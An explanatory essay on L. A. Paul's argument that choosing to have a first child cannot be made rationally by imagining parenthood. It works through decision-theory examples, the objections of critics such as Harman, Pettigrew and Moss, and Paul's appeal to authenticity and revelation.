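# L. A. Paul's parenthood case and the puzzle of transformative choice

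## The choice to have a child and Paul's argument

A transformative choice is a decision about an experience that a person has never had and that may change what the person cares about. The example philosophers argue over most is whether to have a first child. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, made it famous by arguing that people cannot rationally make this choice the way most of them try to, by imagining what parenthood would be like for them. She first posted the argument in July 2012 as a draft, *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?* She and the sociologist Kieran Healy followed it in February 2013 with a plain-language version, *What you Can't Expect when you're Expecting*. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) extended the argument to careers and other life choices, and a journal paper, *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), sets out the parenthood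 case at length.

Paul asks you to imagine that you have no children but could have one, since you have the health, the money, and a willing partner. The two of you talk it over, try to picture life with a child of your own, compare it with life without one, and choose whichever looks better. Paul thinks this is how people in modern Western culture are told to decide. Guides for prospective parents tell readers to picture themselves in five and ten years' time, and to ask whether they would be content as a mother or father and whether a baby would make life more meaningful. You and your partner are trying to estimate subjective value, Paul's term for the value an outcome has for a person that depends on what it is like to live it.

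Nothing about this looks foolish. Paul's claim is that it fails anyway, whichever answer the couple reach.

### Expected utility, by way of lunch

The argument relies on a simple version of decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. A utility is a number representing how much a person values an outcome. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 representing how strongly a person believes that something is or will be true. To find the expected utility of an option, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by your credence that it will happen, then add up the results. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility.

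Suppose a café offers soup, which is always decent, and fish, which is excellent when fresh and poor when it isn't. You give the soup a utility of 6, fresh fish 10 and stale fish 1, and your credence that today's fish is fresh is 0.7. The soup's expected utility is 6. The fish gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, so you should order the fish. The general formula, for an act A and the various states S that the world might be in, is

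$$EU(A) = \sum_{S} p(A > S)\, u(A \wedge S)$$

where p(A > S) is your credence that S would be the state of the world if you did A, and u(A ∧ S) is the utility of doing A in that state.

People rarely use exact numbers to make everyday choices like what to have for lunch, and Paul doesn't ask them to. She accepts rough values and rough credences, and allows for some ignorance and error. But she does require you to have at least an approximate value for every outcome that matters, and those values must be reasonable for you to hold. A man who hears voices and attacks the people around him may be reasoning flawlessly from what he believes and wants, but nobody would call the attack rational.

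In the café both demands are easy to meet, because you have eaten fish before. The 10 and the 1 come from memory.

### Mary, Vegemite and two kinds of transformation

Instead of the fish, the choice could involve a food unlike anything you have tasted. The stock example, from the philosopher David Lewis, is Vegemite, a yeast-based Australian spread. If you haven't tasted Vegemite, you don't know what it is like to taste it, and no number of lessons will teach you. Lewis (1983) allowed one exception in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, for cases where someone produces the same experience in you artificially. He returned to the example in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), which grew out of a 1981 talk and which Paul quotes.

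Her other example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. In his *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact, including everything a finished neuroscience could teach her about colour vision. Then she leaves the room, sees something red, and learns what seeing red is like. Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical. He reasoned that if Mary knew all the physical facts and still had something to learn, then some facts are not physical. Lewis disagreed, holding that Mary gains no new fact, only new abilities to recognise the experience, to imagine it, and to predict her own behaviour by imagining.

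Paul takes no side in that dispute. Her argument needs only the point both camps accept, that Mary lacked something before she left the room. But the couple at the kitchen table are relying on imagination, so Paul has to address that too, and here Lewis's account fits better than Jackson's. Jackson says that Mary's powers of imagination are beside the point, since what counts is that she does not know. Lewis remarks that someone who knows the taste of Vegemite can easily predict whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream, and the couple want to make that sort of prediction about parenthood. In her later summary of the book, *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul similarly describes experience as giving a person new abilities to imagine and simulate situations that involve it.

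She also makes Mary more ordinary. Jackson's Mary could perhaps work out from her neuroscience which feelings and desires seeing red would cause in her. Real people can't predict their own reactions this way, so Paul drops the assumption. Her Mary doesn't know whether red will delight or frighten her. Even if someone told her it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how intense the fright would be, or what it is like to be afraid while seeing red. So she can't say how good or bad leaving the room would be.

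An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, such as what the experience is like. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or what it is like to be her. A first taste of Vegemite is only epistemically transformative, since you learn what it tastes like but still want what you wanted before. Personal transformation can also come alone. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, lists divorce and therapy among the experiences that can change someone's values. A person going through a second divorce already knows what divorce is like, but may still come out of it caring about different things. Richard Pettigrew makes the general point in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), that a personally transformative experience need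 not teach you anything new.

A transformative experience, in Paul's strict sense, changes a person both epistemically and personally. She thinks the two changes are usually connected, because learning what something is like can change what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* is more cautious and allows that the personal change may simply arise alongside the epistemic one.

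Another philosopher, Edna Ullmann-Margalit, had already raised the problem of personal transformation. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, and again in *Big Decisions* (2006), she argued that decision theory suits only middle-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics suits middle-sized objects. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021), an essay on the Oxford University Press blog, illustrates the idea with groceries. Planning the week's shopping is a medium decision, and weighing pros and cons works well for it. Choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes is a small one, where you just pick because there is nothing to weigh. A big decision may change the beliefs and desires you would use to weigh the options. Ullmann-Margalit called making such a decision "opting", and she thought people could not do it rationally, though perhaps they could do it reasonably. Paul connected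 this problem to the one raised by Lewis and Jackson. According to Villiger's survey *Transformative Experience* (2024), nobody before Paul had worked out how deeply the two problems are related.

### The argument

Paul argues that having a first child is more like seeing red for the first time than like trying one more kind of fish. She points to the experience of seeing and touching your own newborn, the physical ordeal of pregnancy and birth, and hormonal changes in both mothers and fathers. Many fathers say they changed when they first saw or held the baby. A parent who feels only numb shock, or who falls into depression, has also experienced something new. None of this proves that the rest of life gives no guidance about parenthood, and several critics think it gives a good deal. Assuming Paul is right, her argument has five steps.

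1. You are choosing by comparing what it would be like for you to have a child with what it would be like to remain childless. The values you need are therefore the values of living those two lives.
2. Having a first child is epistemically transformative. Until you have had one, you cannot know what it is like.
3. If you cannot know what an outcome is like, you cannot rationally assign it a value of this kind, even an approximate one.
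4. To choose rationally by expected utility, you need at least an approximate value for each outcome that matters.
5. So you cannot rationally choose on this basis, either to have a child or to remain childless.

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew describes a bet that shows how a single unknown utility can prevent you from comparing your options. Someone offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, you get toast with Vegemite, which you have never eaten; if it lands tails, you lose £1. Your credence in each outcome is a half. You know how much you would mind losing the pound, and you know the value of declining the bet, since that leaves things as they are. But you don't know the utility of the toast, so you can't calculate the expected utility of accepting. The couple's position is worse, because their whole decision depends on the utility they don't know.

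If prospective parents simply assigned a number to the value of having a child, Paul says, their choice would rest on a belief they have no right to. She borrows a comparison from the decision theorist Paul Weirich, in which a traveller takes the train because of an irrational belief that the plane will crash. The traveller's choice is irrational even if it maximises expected utility given that belief. Some prospective parents will happen to imagine a value close to the truth, but that doesn't make their choice rational, because they had no grounds for the value when they chose.

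The argument depends most on its third step, which is less secure than it first looks. Knowing what something is like is different from knowing how much you would value it, and Paul partly concedes this. She imagines a perfect physical duplicate of you who has a child and reports back. The duplicate probably couldn't convey to you what it is like, but Paul grants that if the duplicate told you what values to assign, you could use decision theory. She sets the case aside as science fiction. Still, it shows that the couple's obstacle is a lack of good evidence about value, which they could conceivably get without having the experience themselves. Many of her critics take up the question of whether the testimony of actual parents can supply some of that evidence.

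Paul doesn't use personal transformation in any of the five steps. She reaches her conclusion from epistemic transformation alone, and the same conclusion holds for trying Vegemite, where it isn't troubling. Personal transformation makes the conclusion matter, because a mistake about breakfast has minor consequences, while a mistake about parenthood can't be undone. It also raises the question of whether the preferences you have now or the ones you would have as a parent should count, and that question would remain even if you knew exactly what parenthood was like.

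### What the conclusion covers

Paul's argument is about one way of choosing whether to have children. It does not imply that having children is irrational or wrong, or that parents ought to regret it. It applies equally to people who decide against children because they are sure they would hate being parents, and Paul mentions those devoted to their careers or lazy weekends. Paul and Healy conclude that people who are happy with their choice, whichever it was, should credit luck rather than their judgement.

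Paul's argument also doesn't apply to people who choose on wholly different grounds. If you want a child solely to pass on your genes, or refuse one solely because you think the planet has too many people, what parenthood would be like for you is irrelevant, and Paul and Healy say that you can choose rationally. They add that few people now decide this way. In earlier times, the need for an heir or another worker on the farm was often reason enough. Someone with mixed motives does not escape the argument so easily, because what parenthood is like might turn out good or bad enough to outweigh everything else. As Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson stress in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), transformative choices therefore come out irrational only if one accepts a particular picture of how people ought to make them, which Paul sees as the cultural paradigm.

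Paul acknowledges that her argument has an uncomfortable consequence. Some people want a child because they expect to love being a parent, and become deeply sad when they find that they cannot have one. By her argument, their response is not rational, since it rests on an estimate that they were in no position to make. She adds that the sadness is not wrong, blameworthy or "subjectively unreasonable". The argument does not apply to people who grieve for a child they wanted without having compared two imagined lives.

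### Which decision theory?

In the 2012 abstract, Paul states that the problem "is not a problem for decision theory". This makes sense given that decision theorists disagree about what utilities are and what the theory is for, though it may seem odd in an argument that uses utilities throughout.

Many decision theorists start with preferences. They lay down conditions that a rational person's preferences must satisfy, such as consistency, and then prove that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, relative to some set of credences and utilities. These credences and utilities only describe her preferences. If she prefers having a child to not having one, her utilities reflect that. She doesn't need to find the value of parenthood by introspection, so it doesn't matter that she can't. Pettigrew calls this the preference-first conception and agrees that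 Paul's cases don't refute it.

Other theorists use expected utility only to evaluate choices, regardless of how a person arrived at them. Villiger gives the example of someone who resolves to start trying for a child if it rains on her next birthday. This is a hopeless way to reason, but on a purely evaluative theory her choice is still rational, provided it maximises expected utility.

Paul needs a theory that differs from both. Its utilities must be psychologically real, such as the actual strength of a person's desires or how good an outcome seems to her, so that there is something for her to know or fail to know. The theory must also guide her deliberation by requiring her to consult those utilities and act on the result. Under these two assumptions, she cannot complete her deliberation if a utility is inaccessible to her. The problem, at least in this form, does not arise without both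 assumptions.

This is little comfort to anyone who actually has to decide. If a woman asks why she should prefer having a child to not having one, a preference-first theorist can only tell her to keep her preferences consistent. An evaluative theorist can tell her that one option is better, but not how to find out which. Pettigrew, who thinks decision theory can meet Paul's challenge, accepts the deliberative reading for this reason. When people are asked to justify a preference, they talk about what they value and what they think will happen.

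### Rules for choosing in ignorance

Decision theorists have rules for people who know very little. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the café that is the soup, because 6 is better than 1. Maximax selects the option with the best possible outcome, which is the fish, because 10 is better than 6. Neither rule uses your credence that the fish is fresh, so both look promising for someone who doesn't know what parenthood would be like.

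Paul replies that these rules are meant for people who don't know how likely the outcomes are, whereas the prospective parent doesn't know how good they would be. In an unfamiliar restaurant in the Midwest, you might play safe and order the steak over the unusual seafood dish. In one with enough Michelin stars, you might gamble on the octopus. Either policy makes sense because you have eaten good and bad steak and seafood, so you know roughly how good or bad the meal could be. But if you have to choose between marmalade and Vegemite by taste on your first morning in Australia, and have never tried Vegemite, you have no such experience to rely on.

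The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objects that you can divide the possibilities into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" and assign a value to each. Paul replies that these labels don't carry enough information, because you would need to know how delicious or disgusting it would be, and you can only learn that by tasting it.

This is a good reply if you are trying to calculate an expected utility, which depends on how bad "disgusting" is. It is weaker against maximin, which needs only the order of the worst outcomes. A visitor who likes marmalade can be fairly confident that it is better than anything that deserves to be called disgusting, however intense, so under maximin the visitor should choose the marmalade. In 2013 Paul and Healy seem to have accepted a similar point about parenthood. They allowed that a play-it-safe rule could help a person choose without any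 special knowledge of what having a child would be like, but they objected to the result. Their example is Suzy, who believes that she would love to have a baby. If the worst outcome of becoming a parent is bitterly regretting it, and this is worse than any outcome of staying childless, then under the rule Suzy should stay childless, and so should everyone else who follows it, whatever their feelings.

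That "if" gives the later and stricter position some support. Childlessness has a worst case too, perhaps a lasting regret at having missed something, and someone has to decide which regret is worse. As Paul notes in the *Précis*, people who pass up a new kind of experience don't know what they are missing. Ranking the worst cases is easy with toast, but with children it may require some of the knowledge that she says nobody has beforehand.

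Weirich also discusses more forgiving models for people who can give only a range of utilities instead of exact ones. Paul answers that we cannot reasonably narrow the range for a first child. This is a claim about how much evidence people have, and someone who has listened to many parents, or has helped bring up a much younger brother, might well dispute it.

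## Estimating the value of parenthood in advance

You can know that a year in solitary confinement would be terrible without having been through it. Most of Paul's critics start from cases like this. They grant that nobody knows what a new experience is like before having it, but they reject the third step of her argument, which says that this stops people from estimating how good or bad the experience would be.

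Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, distinguish what an experience is like from how much a person values it, because two people can value the same experience differently. For example, Mary may prefer the taste of sugar to that of salt, while her prison guard prefers salt.

They also point out that Paul's argument would make almost every choice irrational, because almost any choice might lead to a new experience, whose value nobody could estimate in advance if the argument were right. Suppose Mary escapes and someone asks her on a date. If she has any credence at all that accepting will one day lead to parenthood, she needs a utility for parenthood before she can work out whether to go. This doesn't show where the argument goes wrong, but it is a good reason to suspect that it does.

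### Closets, dogs and anchovies

One source of evidence is testimony from people who have had an experience, including how much they value it. Dougherty and colleagues describe a funfair with a free "Mystery Closet", in which customers undergo an extremely rare experience. Thousands have gone in, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too, so she should go in. Her credences should also reflect mixed reports. If half of the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she should give each outcome a credence of 0.5.

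You can also estimate the value of an experience by watching how others behave. Suppose a dog called Sparky runs along a beach, fetches a ball from the sea and chases a seagull, wagging his tail throughout. You don't know what it is like to be a dog, but you can see that he is having a wonderful time. Similarly, a lifelong teetotaller can tell from a film that a laughing drunk is enjoying herself.

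The remaining source is your experience of similar things. Mary hasn't tasted Vegemite, but she can read that it is intensely salty and savoury, like soy sauce, parmesan or anchovies. If every such food has revolted her, she can predict that Vegemite will too. Dougherty and colleagues think a childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts, has similar grounds for predicting how much he would value being a parent. Krishnamurthy, in *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, compares most prospective parents to a Mary who has lived in a pink room and so knows something about seeing red. Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You’re Expecting*, argues that if what parenthood is like outweighs everything else, as Paul suggests it may, you only need to predict whether it will be good or bad for someone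 like you.

Paul rejects the idea that similar experiences can show you what having a child would be like. Looking after a niece, she says, is different in kind from having your own child, and it doesn't produce the same hormonal changes. Hearing that Vegemite resembles Marmite doesn't tell you how it tastes if you haven't tasted Marmite either. She makes an exception for people who have experienced something very similar to having a child, but her example is someone who already has one. In effect, anyone whose experience is close enough to be informative has already been through the transformation. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, she agrees that things are less clear for second and third children and says she is focusing on the first.

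This reply fails because the critics' argument requires much less than exact knowledge of what parenthood is like. For example, a visitor who hates anchovies has a good reason to choose marmalade over Vegemite, even though she knows no more than Mary does about exactly how Vegemite tastes.

### Not knowing which experience you will have

Dougherty and colleagues also offer an explanation of why Paul's argument seems convincing. They distinguish "qualia-ignorance", not knowing what a particular experience is like, from "which-ignorance", not knowing which of several experiences you will have. Under a grey sky, you may not know whether you will walk home wet or dry, but you know what both are like. Conversely, if there is a single way it feels to find an insect by echolocation, you know which experience a bat is having when it finds one, but not what that experience is like.

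Dougherty and colleagues say that Mary's doubt about whether red will delight or frighten her is mostly which-ignorance, which decision theory is designed to handle. Mary can assign one credence to delight and another to fright, as you did with fresh and stale fish. They say the same about an example in Paul's book, in which you consider becoming a vampire but can't tell whether you would enjoy chicken blood or find it disgusting.

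They admit that assigning the credences can be hard. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Evidence about parenthood can be just as hard to weigh. Some of your friends rave and others complain, and nobody has told you how to combine their reports. Perhaps the right response is a range of credences instead of a single number. But the same difficulty arises with the bag, which involves no transformative experience, so they conclude that the novelty of parenthood isn't the cause.

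In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, Paul conceded that Mary can rationally rely on testimony about the closet and, in the simple case, about durian. But she replied that people differ widely in how much they value many transformative experiences. Dougherty and colleagues agree that this makes testimony harder to use, so the disagreement is largely about how good the evidence is.

### Harman on friends, boxes and gladness

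Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood has to be like seeing red for the first time. She sometimes felt like a parent to her sister, who is seven years younger, and she watched a close friend bring up a baby, whom she came to love. When she had her own child, loving it felt much as she had imagined. Since Paul says nobody can know beforehand what having a child will be like, one person who did know would refute her. But Harman is judging her earlier expectations in hindsight, and people can easily overestimate how much they knew beforehand.

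Harman's other argument grants, for the sake of discussion, that nobody can imagine parenthood beforehand. She describes two mysterious boxes. Everyone who has opened the first reports an amazing new experience and seems more fulfilled afterwards, while everyone who has opened the second reports a horrible one and seems lastingly less happy. This is enough to know which box to open. Harman then introduces Cecile, who can't imagine a parent's devotion, exhaustion or lack of time. Her friends with children can tell her what parenthood has brought into their lives, good and bad, and older friends without children can do the same for childlessness. They may leave things out, as people long did with postpartum depression. But whether a decision is rational depends on the evidence the person has, so gaps that Cecile doesn't know about make her decision riskier without making it irrational.

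Harman sees a more specific danger in this kind of testimony. Because parents love their children, they can reasonably be glad that their children exist, even if their own lives are worse as a result. A parent who is glad she had a child can therefore wrongly conclude that she is better off for it.

Harman gives the example of a fourteen-year-old who reasons that she should conceive now because she would love her child and be glad she did. Her prediction may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because she doesn't yet have the love that would make her gladness reasonable. A student who revises tonight because she will be glad of it tomorrow reasons well, since she already cares about passing the exam.

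Harman answers that Cecile should ask parents for their reasons. If a mother's only reason is that she wouldn't otherwise have her son, Cecile should discount her claim to be better off. If the mother can describe what she gained, what she gave up and how her life would probably have gone without children, Cecile can learn from her. People can distinguish being glad they had a child from thinking they should have had one. For example, a woman who had a baby as a teenager can say that she is glad she did, even though she shouldn't have.

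This test works in conversation, but surveys rarely record people's reasons. The First Things opinion piece *Parenthood Wins Hands Down* cites a 1976 survey of about 1,400 American parents in which 91% said they would have children again and 7% said they would not. Parents who love their children might answer this way whether or not parenthood had made them better off. The article also cites a 2003 Gallup poll in which only 24% of childless adults over 40 would choose to have no children if they could start again, with another 5% undecided. Love for an existing child can't explain that result. But some of these people never chose to be childless, and Harman notes that people tend to idealise the lives they didn't lead.

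### Fine-graining

Suppose Cecile has collected her reports. Pettigrew offers a way to use them, which he calls redescription in his early work and fine-graining later. It treats your unknown future utility as one more uncertain fact about the world, like the freshness of the fish. You list the utility functions you might turn out to have, u₁ to uₙ, and write Uᵢ for the possibility that yours is uᵢ. Then you split each state S into finer states, one for each Uᵢ, and the formula for expected utility becomes

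$$EU(A) = \sum_{S}\sum_{i} p\big(A > (S \wedge U_i)\big)\, u_i(A \wedge S)$$

You can use this formula without knowing what parenthood is like. In a state where you would value parenthood at 10, its utility is 10. You only have to estimate how likely each state is, and you can gather evidence about that in the usual way.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, applies the method to someone who is deciding whether to adopt and is certain that the application would succeed. He supposes that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. If you adopt these proportions as your credences, the expected utility of becoming a parent is

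$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times (-12) = -0.8$$

If remaining childless is worth 0, you shouldn't adopt, even though seven parents in ten value being parents. Moving 0.1 of credence from the worst case to the best changes the sum to 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × (−12) = 1.4, which means you should. Moving just under 0.04 is enough to change the verdict. With the original credences, raising the worst value from −12 to −9 also changes it, bringing the total to 0.1. The numbers are made up, and for many people the choice won't be this close, but the example shows that you need to know roughly how common the bad cases are and how bad they get. A full calculation would also treat the value of childlessness as uncertain.

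The utilities also have to be assigned, and the standard method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. If your best outcome is worth 10 and your worst 0, and you are indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome is worth 7.5. Randell objects that risk can itself be part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineers wouldn't value a perfectly safe climb in the same way, and a teacher may be proud of having stayed committed when she could have become cynical. If so, we can't accurately measure the value of these experiences from people's attitudes to gambles. This is a bigger problem for precise figures than for Cecile's rough estimate.

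### Lucky and unlucky parents

Paul anticipates the appeal to statistics and divides people into four classes. Lucky Parents are better off overall than they would have been without children, and Unlucky Parents are worse off. Lucky Child-frees are better off than they would have been as parents, and Unlucky Child-frees are worse off. If Lucky Parents far outnumbered Unlucky Parents, and Unlucky Child-frees far outnumbered Lucky ones, having a child might seem rational on those grounds alone.

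When Paul wrote, she thought the evidence leaned the other way, if at all. She cited 2005 and 2008 work by the sociologists Robin Simon and Ranae Evenson, which found that no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than non-parents. The researchers grouped parents by income, marital status, gender, race and education, and included those whose children had left home. A 2004 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found lower well-being among parents, while a 2013 study found higher life satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. Paul called the results mixed and controversial. She says that if you reject them, you have no evidence to go on, and if you accept them, you should remain childless whatever you feel.

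Other studies make that second conclusion less secure. Pew Research Center describes 2014 research from Princeton and Stony Brook that found little difference in life satisfaction between parents and non-parents after accounting for marital status, income, education and religion. A research review quoted by Econlib (2014) reports that young parents are less happy than their childless peers, while middle-aged and older parents are at least as happy as theirs. According to Pocket's *It Isn’t the Kids. It’s the Cost of Raising Them*, the economists David Blanchflower and Andrew Clark found that children tend to be associated with greater happiness after adjusting for financial strain. That is encouraging for a rich couple, but less so for a couple who would struggle to afford a child.

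We can't infer the sizes of Paul's four classes from any of these comparisons. Her classes depend on how the same person would have fared with and without children, and surveys compare different people. Averages also don't show how widely the effects vary. If parents and non-parents are equally satisfied on average, parenthood may make little difference to anyone, or it may greatly improve the lives of half of parents and damage the lives of the other half. These are very different prospects for someone who is afraid of the worst case. Harman adds that parenthood may be worth having for its meaning even if it lowers everyday happiness. If she is right, a happiness survey measures only part of what Cecile wants to know.

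### Predicting your own feelings

Paul's couple use their imaginations to predict how parenthood would feel. Psychologists call this "affective forecasting" and have studied how well it works. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) reports that people often overestimate how much a future event will affect their happiness. When asked how happy a blind person is, for example, they tend to imagine becoming blind instead of living with blindness. Prospective parents may make a similar mistake if they judge the next twenty years by the first sleepless weeks.

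The errors don't all go in one direction. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that some studies have found underestimates and others accurate forecasts. Levine, Lench and colleagues found that forecasts are more accurate when people later report their feelings about the event itself, or report them straight afterwards, than when they report how they feel in general after a delay. If this carries over to parenthood, you might correctly predict how you will feel about your child and still be wrong about how satisfied you will be with your life. It may well not, though. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* that several of the existing studies concern specific and often rare events, such as election results, whereas parenthood involves many years of care.

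Psychologists have also found that people can improve a forecast simply by asking others who have already been through the event. This gives some support to both Paul's distrust of the couple's imagination and her critics' recommendation of testimony.

Paul and the psychologist Sally Xie are studying parents directly. According to Templeton Ideas, expectant parents complete a survey three months before the birth that asks, among other things, what they think they will learn from being a parent. Three months after the birth, they complete a similar survey and say how accurate their hopes and fears were. Following the same people through the change tests Paul's claims about learning better than comparing parents with non-parents. But three months is very early to judge the value of parenthood, and everyone in the study is already expecting a child.

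### What if you are not like other parents?

Even an excellent survey might mislead you if you are unlike the people who answered it. Pettigrew himself imagines a survey in which 70% of parents assign parenthood a high utility and 30% a low one. You might reasonably set your credences to match, but you would drop them if you learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from yours in every other part of life.

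Sarah Moss bases an objection to fine-graining on this worry. According to Pettigrew, she holds that credences can give you a reason to act only if they amount to knowledge, and that credences copied from a general statistic usually don't. Suppose you give a man you have just met a 0.7% chance of dying in the next year because you know that about 0.7% of living people will. You also know that he is 35, and you can't rule out that the rate for 35-year-olds is quite different. A prospective parent likewise belongs to many groups, such as adoptive parents, gay fathers, or parents with a certain amount of help from their families, and parenthood may go differently in each. You can ignore this when choosing a spread for your toast, but Moss thinks the stakes are too high to ignore it when deciding whether to have a child.

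Pettigrew replies that the problem also arises in cases that don't involve new experiences. A doctor whose treatment cured 98% of trial patients can't rule out that her own patient belongs to a group with worse odds. He agrees that you shouldn't copy one statistic when you know that other groups matter, and says that the resulting credences would be unjustified. His solution is to include the uncertainty about groups in the calculation, which doesn't require ruling any of them out. Suppose you are a moderately anxious person and think that anxious parents may fare differently. You give a credence of 0.5 to the possibility that they fare like all other parents, for whom the expected utility was −0.8. You give the other 0.5 to the possibility that 5% of them get a value of 10, 45% get 3 and 50% get −12, which gives an expected utility of −4.15. Your overall expected utility is the average of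 the two, about −2.5.

Moss could insist that you must also allow for every factor that matters, including those you have never thought of. Pettigrew answers that by this standard hardly anyone could know that there is at least a 50% chance of rain in the next ten minutes.

His method still needs some evidence about how much the groups differ, and little exists. In a reader survey reported in Slate Star Codex's *Bundles Of Joy* (2018), more emotionally stable parents were happier with their decision to have children, but the correlation was only 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. Other traits were about as weakly correlated, and satisfaction was generally high. This offers only limited reassurance to anxious people, because the readers of one blog are an unusual group and the survey asked about happiness with the decision, where Harman's warning about gladness applies.

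Pettigrew also notes that orthodox decision theory can permit more than one choice, because evidence sometimes justifies several sets of credences and you may adopt any of them. If a couple's evidence justifies both the credences that gave −0.8 and those that gave 1.4, they can rationally choose either to have a child or not to.

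## Authenticity, discovery and other grounds for choosing

Better evidence might let a prospective parent estimate quite well how much she would value having a child. Paul says that even then, a woman who relies on statistics about other people may be choosing rationally, but the choice isn't really her own.

### Sally and Anne

Paul (2015) describes Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but stays childless because she knows this will maximise her utility. Anne, in the same paper, has always thought a child would make her miserable but has one because she knows this will maximise her utility. Paul finds both decisions bizarre, and in her book she says that Sally seems to be "giving up her autonomy for the sake of rationality". Sally's choice lacks authenticity, which for Paul means making a personal choice from your own first-person perspective.

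Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre here. Anne used to believe she would hate being a parent, and evidence changed her mind. The utility she maximises is her own and depends on her own preferences. They think Paul confuses two ways of deliberating "first-personally". You can imagine an outcome from the inside, or you can aim to satisfy your own desires. Only the second has any plausible connection with authenticity, and you can do it by listening to other people. Someone who enters the Mystery Closet because thousands of customers loved it is still trying to get what she wants.

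Bykvist (2019), in *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, suspects that Paul has a different Sally in mind, who has no view about children and stays childless because a social scientist told her to. This Sally has given someone else control over her future. But if Sally wants a child because she expects it to make her happy, and decides against it after learning that it probably wouldn't, she is only using information to get what she wants.

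The psychologist Paul Bloom debated the case with L. A. Paul in *Slate*. He agrees that happiness data would be irrelevant if Sally wanted a child whether or not it made her happy. Otherwise, he thinks she should use the data. Everything Sally knows about antibiotics comes from their effects on other people, and we would think she was mad to refuse to take them for that reason.

L. A. Paul answers that the data describe an average, while Sally may be certain that only motherhood will make her happy. Sally's mother, Janet, who knows her well, is sure of it too. Whether Sally should trust the experts or Janet is a hard question, but it is about which evidence is better. Janet's opinion comes from someone other than Sally, just as survey data do, so the example doesn't show that relying on other people is inauthentic.

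Paul also concedes a great deal in this exchange. If the data are good enough, she says, the only rational way to choose is to rely on the science, and one day deciding to have a child might be as simple as deciding to take antibiotics. Her remaining objections are that psychology can't yet offer such data, and that ignoring your own strongest convictions means a real loss of autonomy.

Paul also makes an exception for some terrible experiences. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, takes her to accept that you can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, even though you have never been mauled and might find it ecstatic. Friedman asks why, if you can dismiss that possibility, you can't dismiss similar doubts about parenthood. Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera have criticised Paul's explanation of the difference. *Transformative experiences, rational decisions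 and shark attacks* (2024) proposes another, that a transformative experience makes rational choice difficult only if it could satisfy some of your new core preferences and frustrate others. Parenthood could easily do both, but a shark attack presumably couldn't. This explanation, however, makes the difficulty depend on conflicting preferences rather than simply on not knowing what the experience is like.

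Paul gives a better defence of authenticity in a later paper, *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), which considers a man, blind from birth, who is thinking about an operation to give him sight. You can tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but he still won't know what seeing green is like. After the operation he would also probably lose some of his skill at getting around, and his relationships would change. Knowing what sighted life is like would help him understand why sight was worth these drawbacks. Similarly, a woman who expects a child to slow her career might learn from a forecast that having one would be worth it, without being able to see why.

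That is a real loss, but it doesn't obviously make her choice inauthentic. Friedman points out that if you badly want a child, the decision is based on your own wants, whether you have always had them, acquired them after meeting a nephew, or formed them by reading the data.

Other critics reject Paul's idea of authenticity itself. According to Villiger, John Campbell objects that she ties it too closely to knowing what an experience is like and neglects external or impersonal factors. Khan objects that her definitions of rational and authentic preferences both presuppose that you can imagine the outcomes. If so, her definitions already rule out both kinds of preference for people facing new experiences. Villiger also notes that, by Paul's standard, even someone who miraculously knew the subjective value of an outcome would not be choosing authentically unless she had imagined the outcome.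 So the physical duplicate in Paul's science-fiction case could make your choice rational but not authentic.

Many people share some of Paul's unease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2022 experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo in which people chose between two potential romantic partners. One was the better match according to a method they were to assume was accurate, and the other was someone they felt more drawn to. Most leaned towards their gut feeling and saw the decision as involving authenticity. This is good evidence that people care about choosing in this way, but they could still be wrong to think that they would betray themselves by following the evidence.

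### Choosing to find out

Paul's own solution is to ask whether you want to discover what being a parent is like and who you would become, rather than whether you would enjoy it. You can want to discover this without already knowing the answer. She calls this kind of discovery revelation, and thinks it can be valuable whether the experience turns out to be good or bad.

For a prospective parent, then, either choice can be rational and authentic. If you choose to have a child, Paul says, you choose to rebuild your life around the child and find out who you become. If you decline, you choose to keep your current life and self, at least for now, and you don't have to pretend to know what parenthood is like. Paul adds that other people therefore shouldn't assume you have failed to see what is best for you. You may prefer to remain who you are even if you would be happier as a parent.

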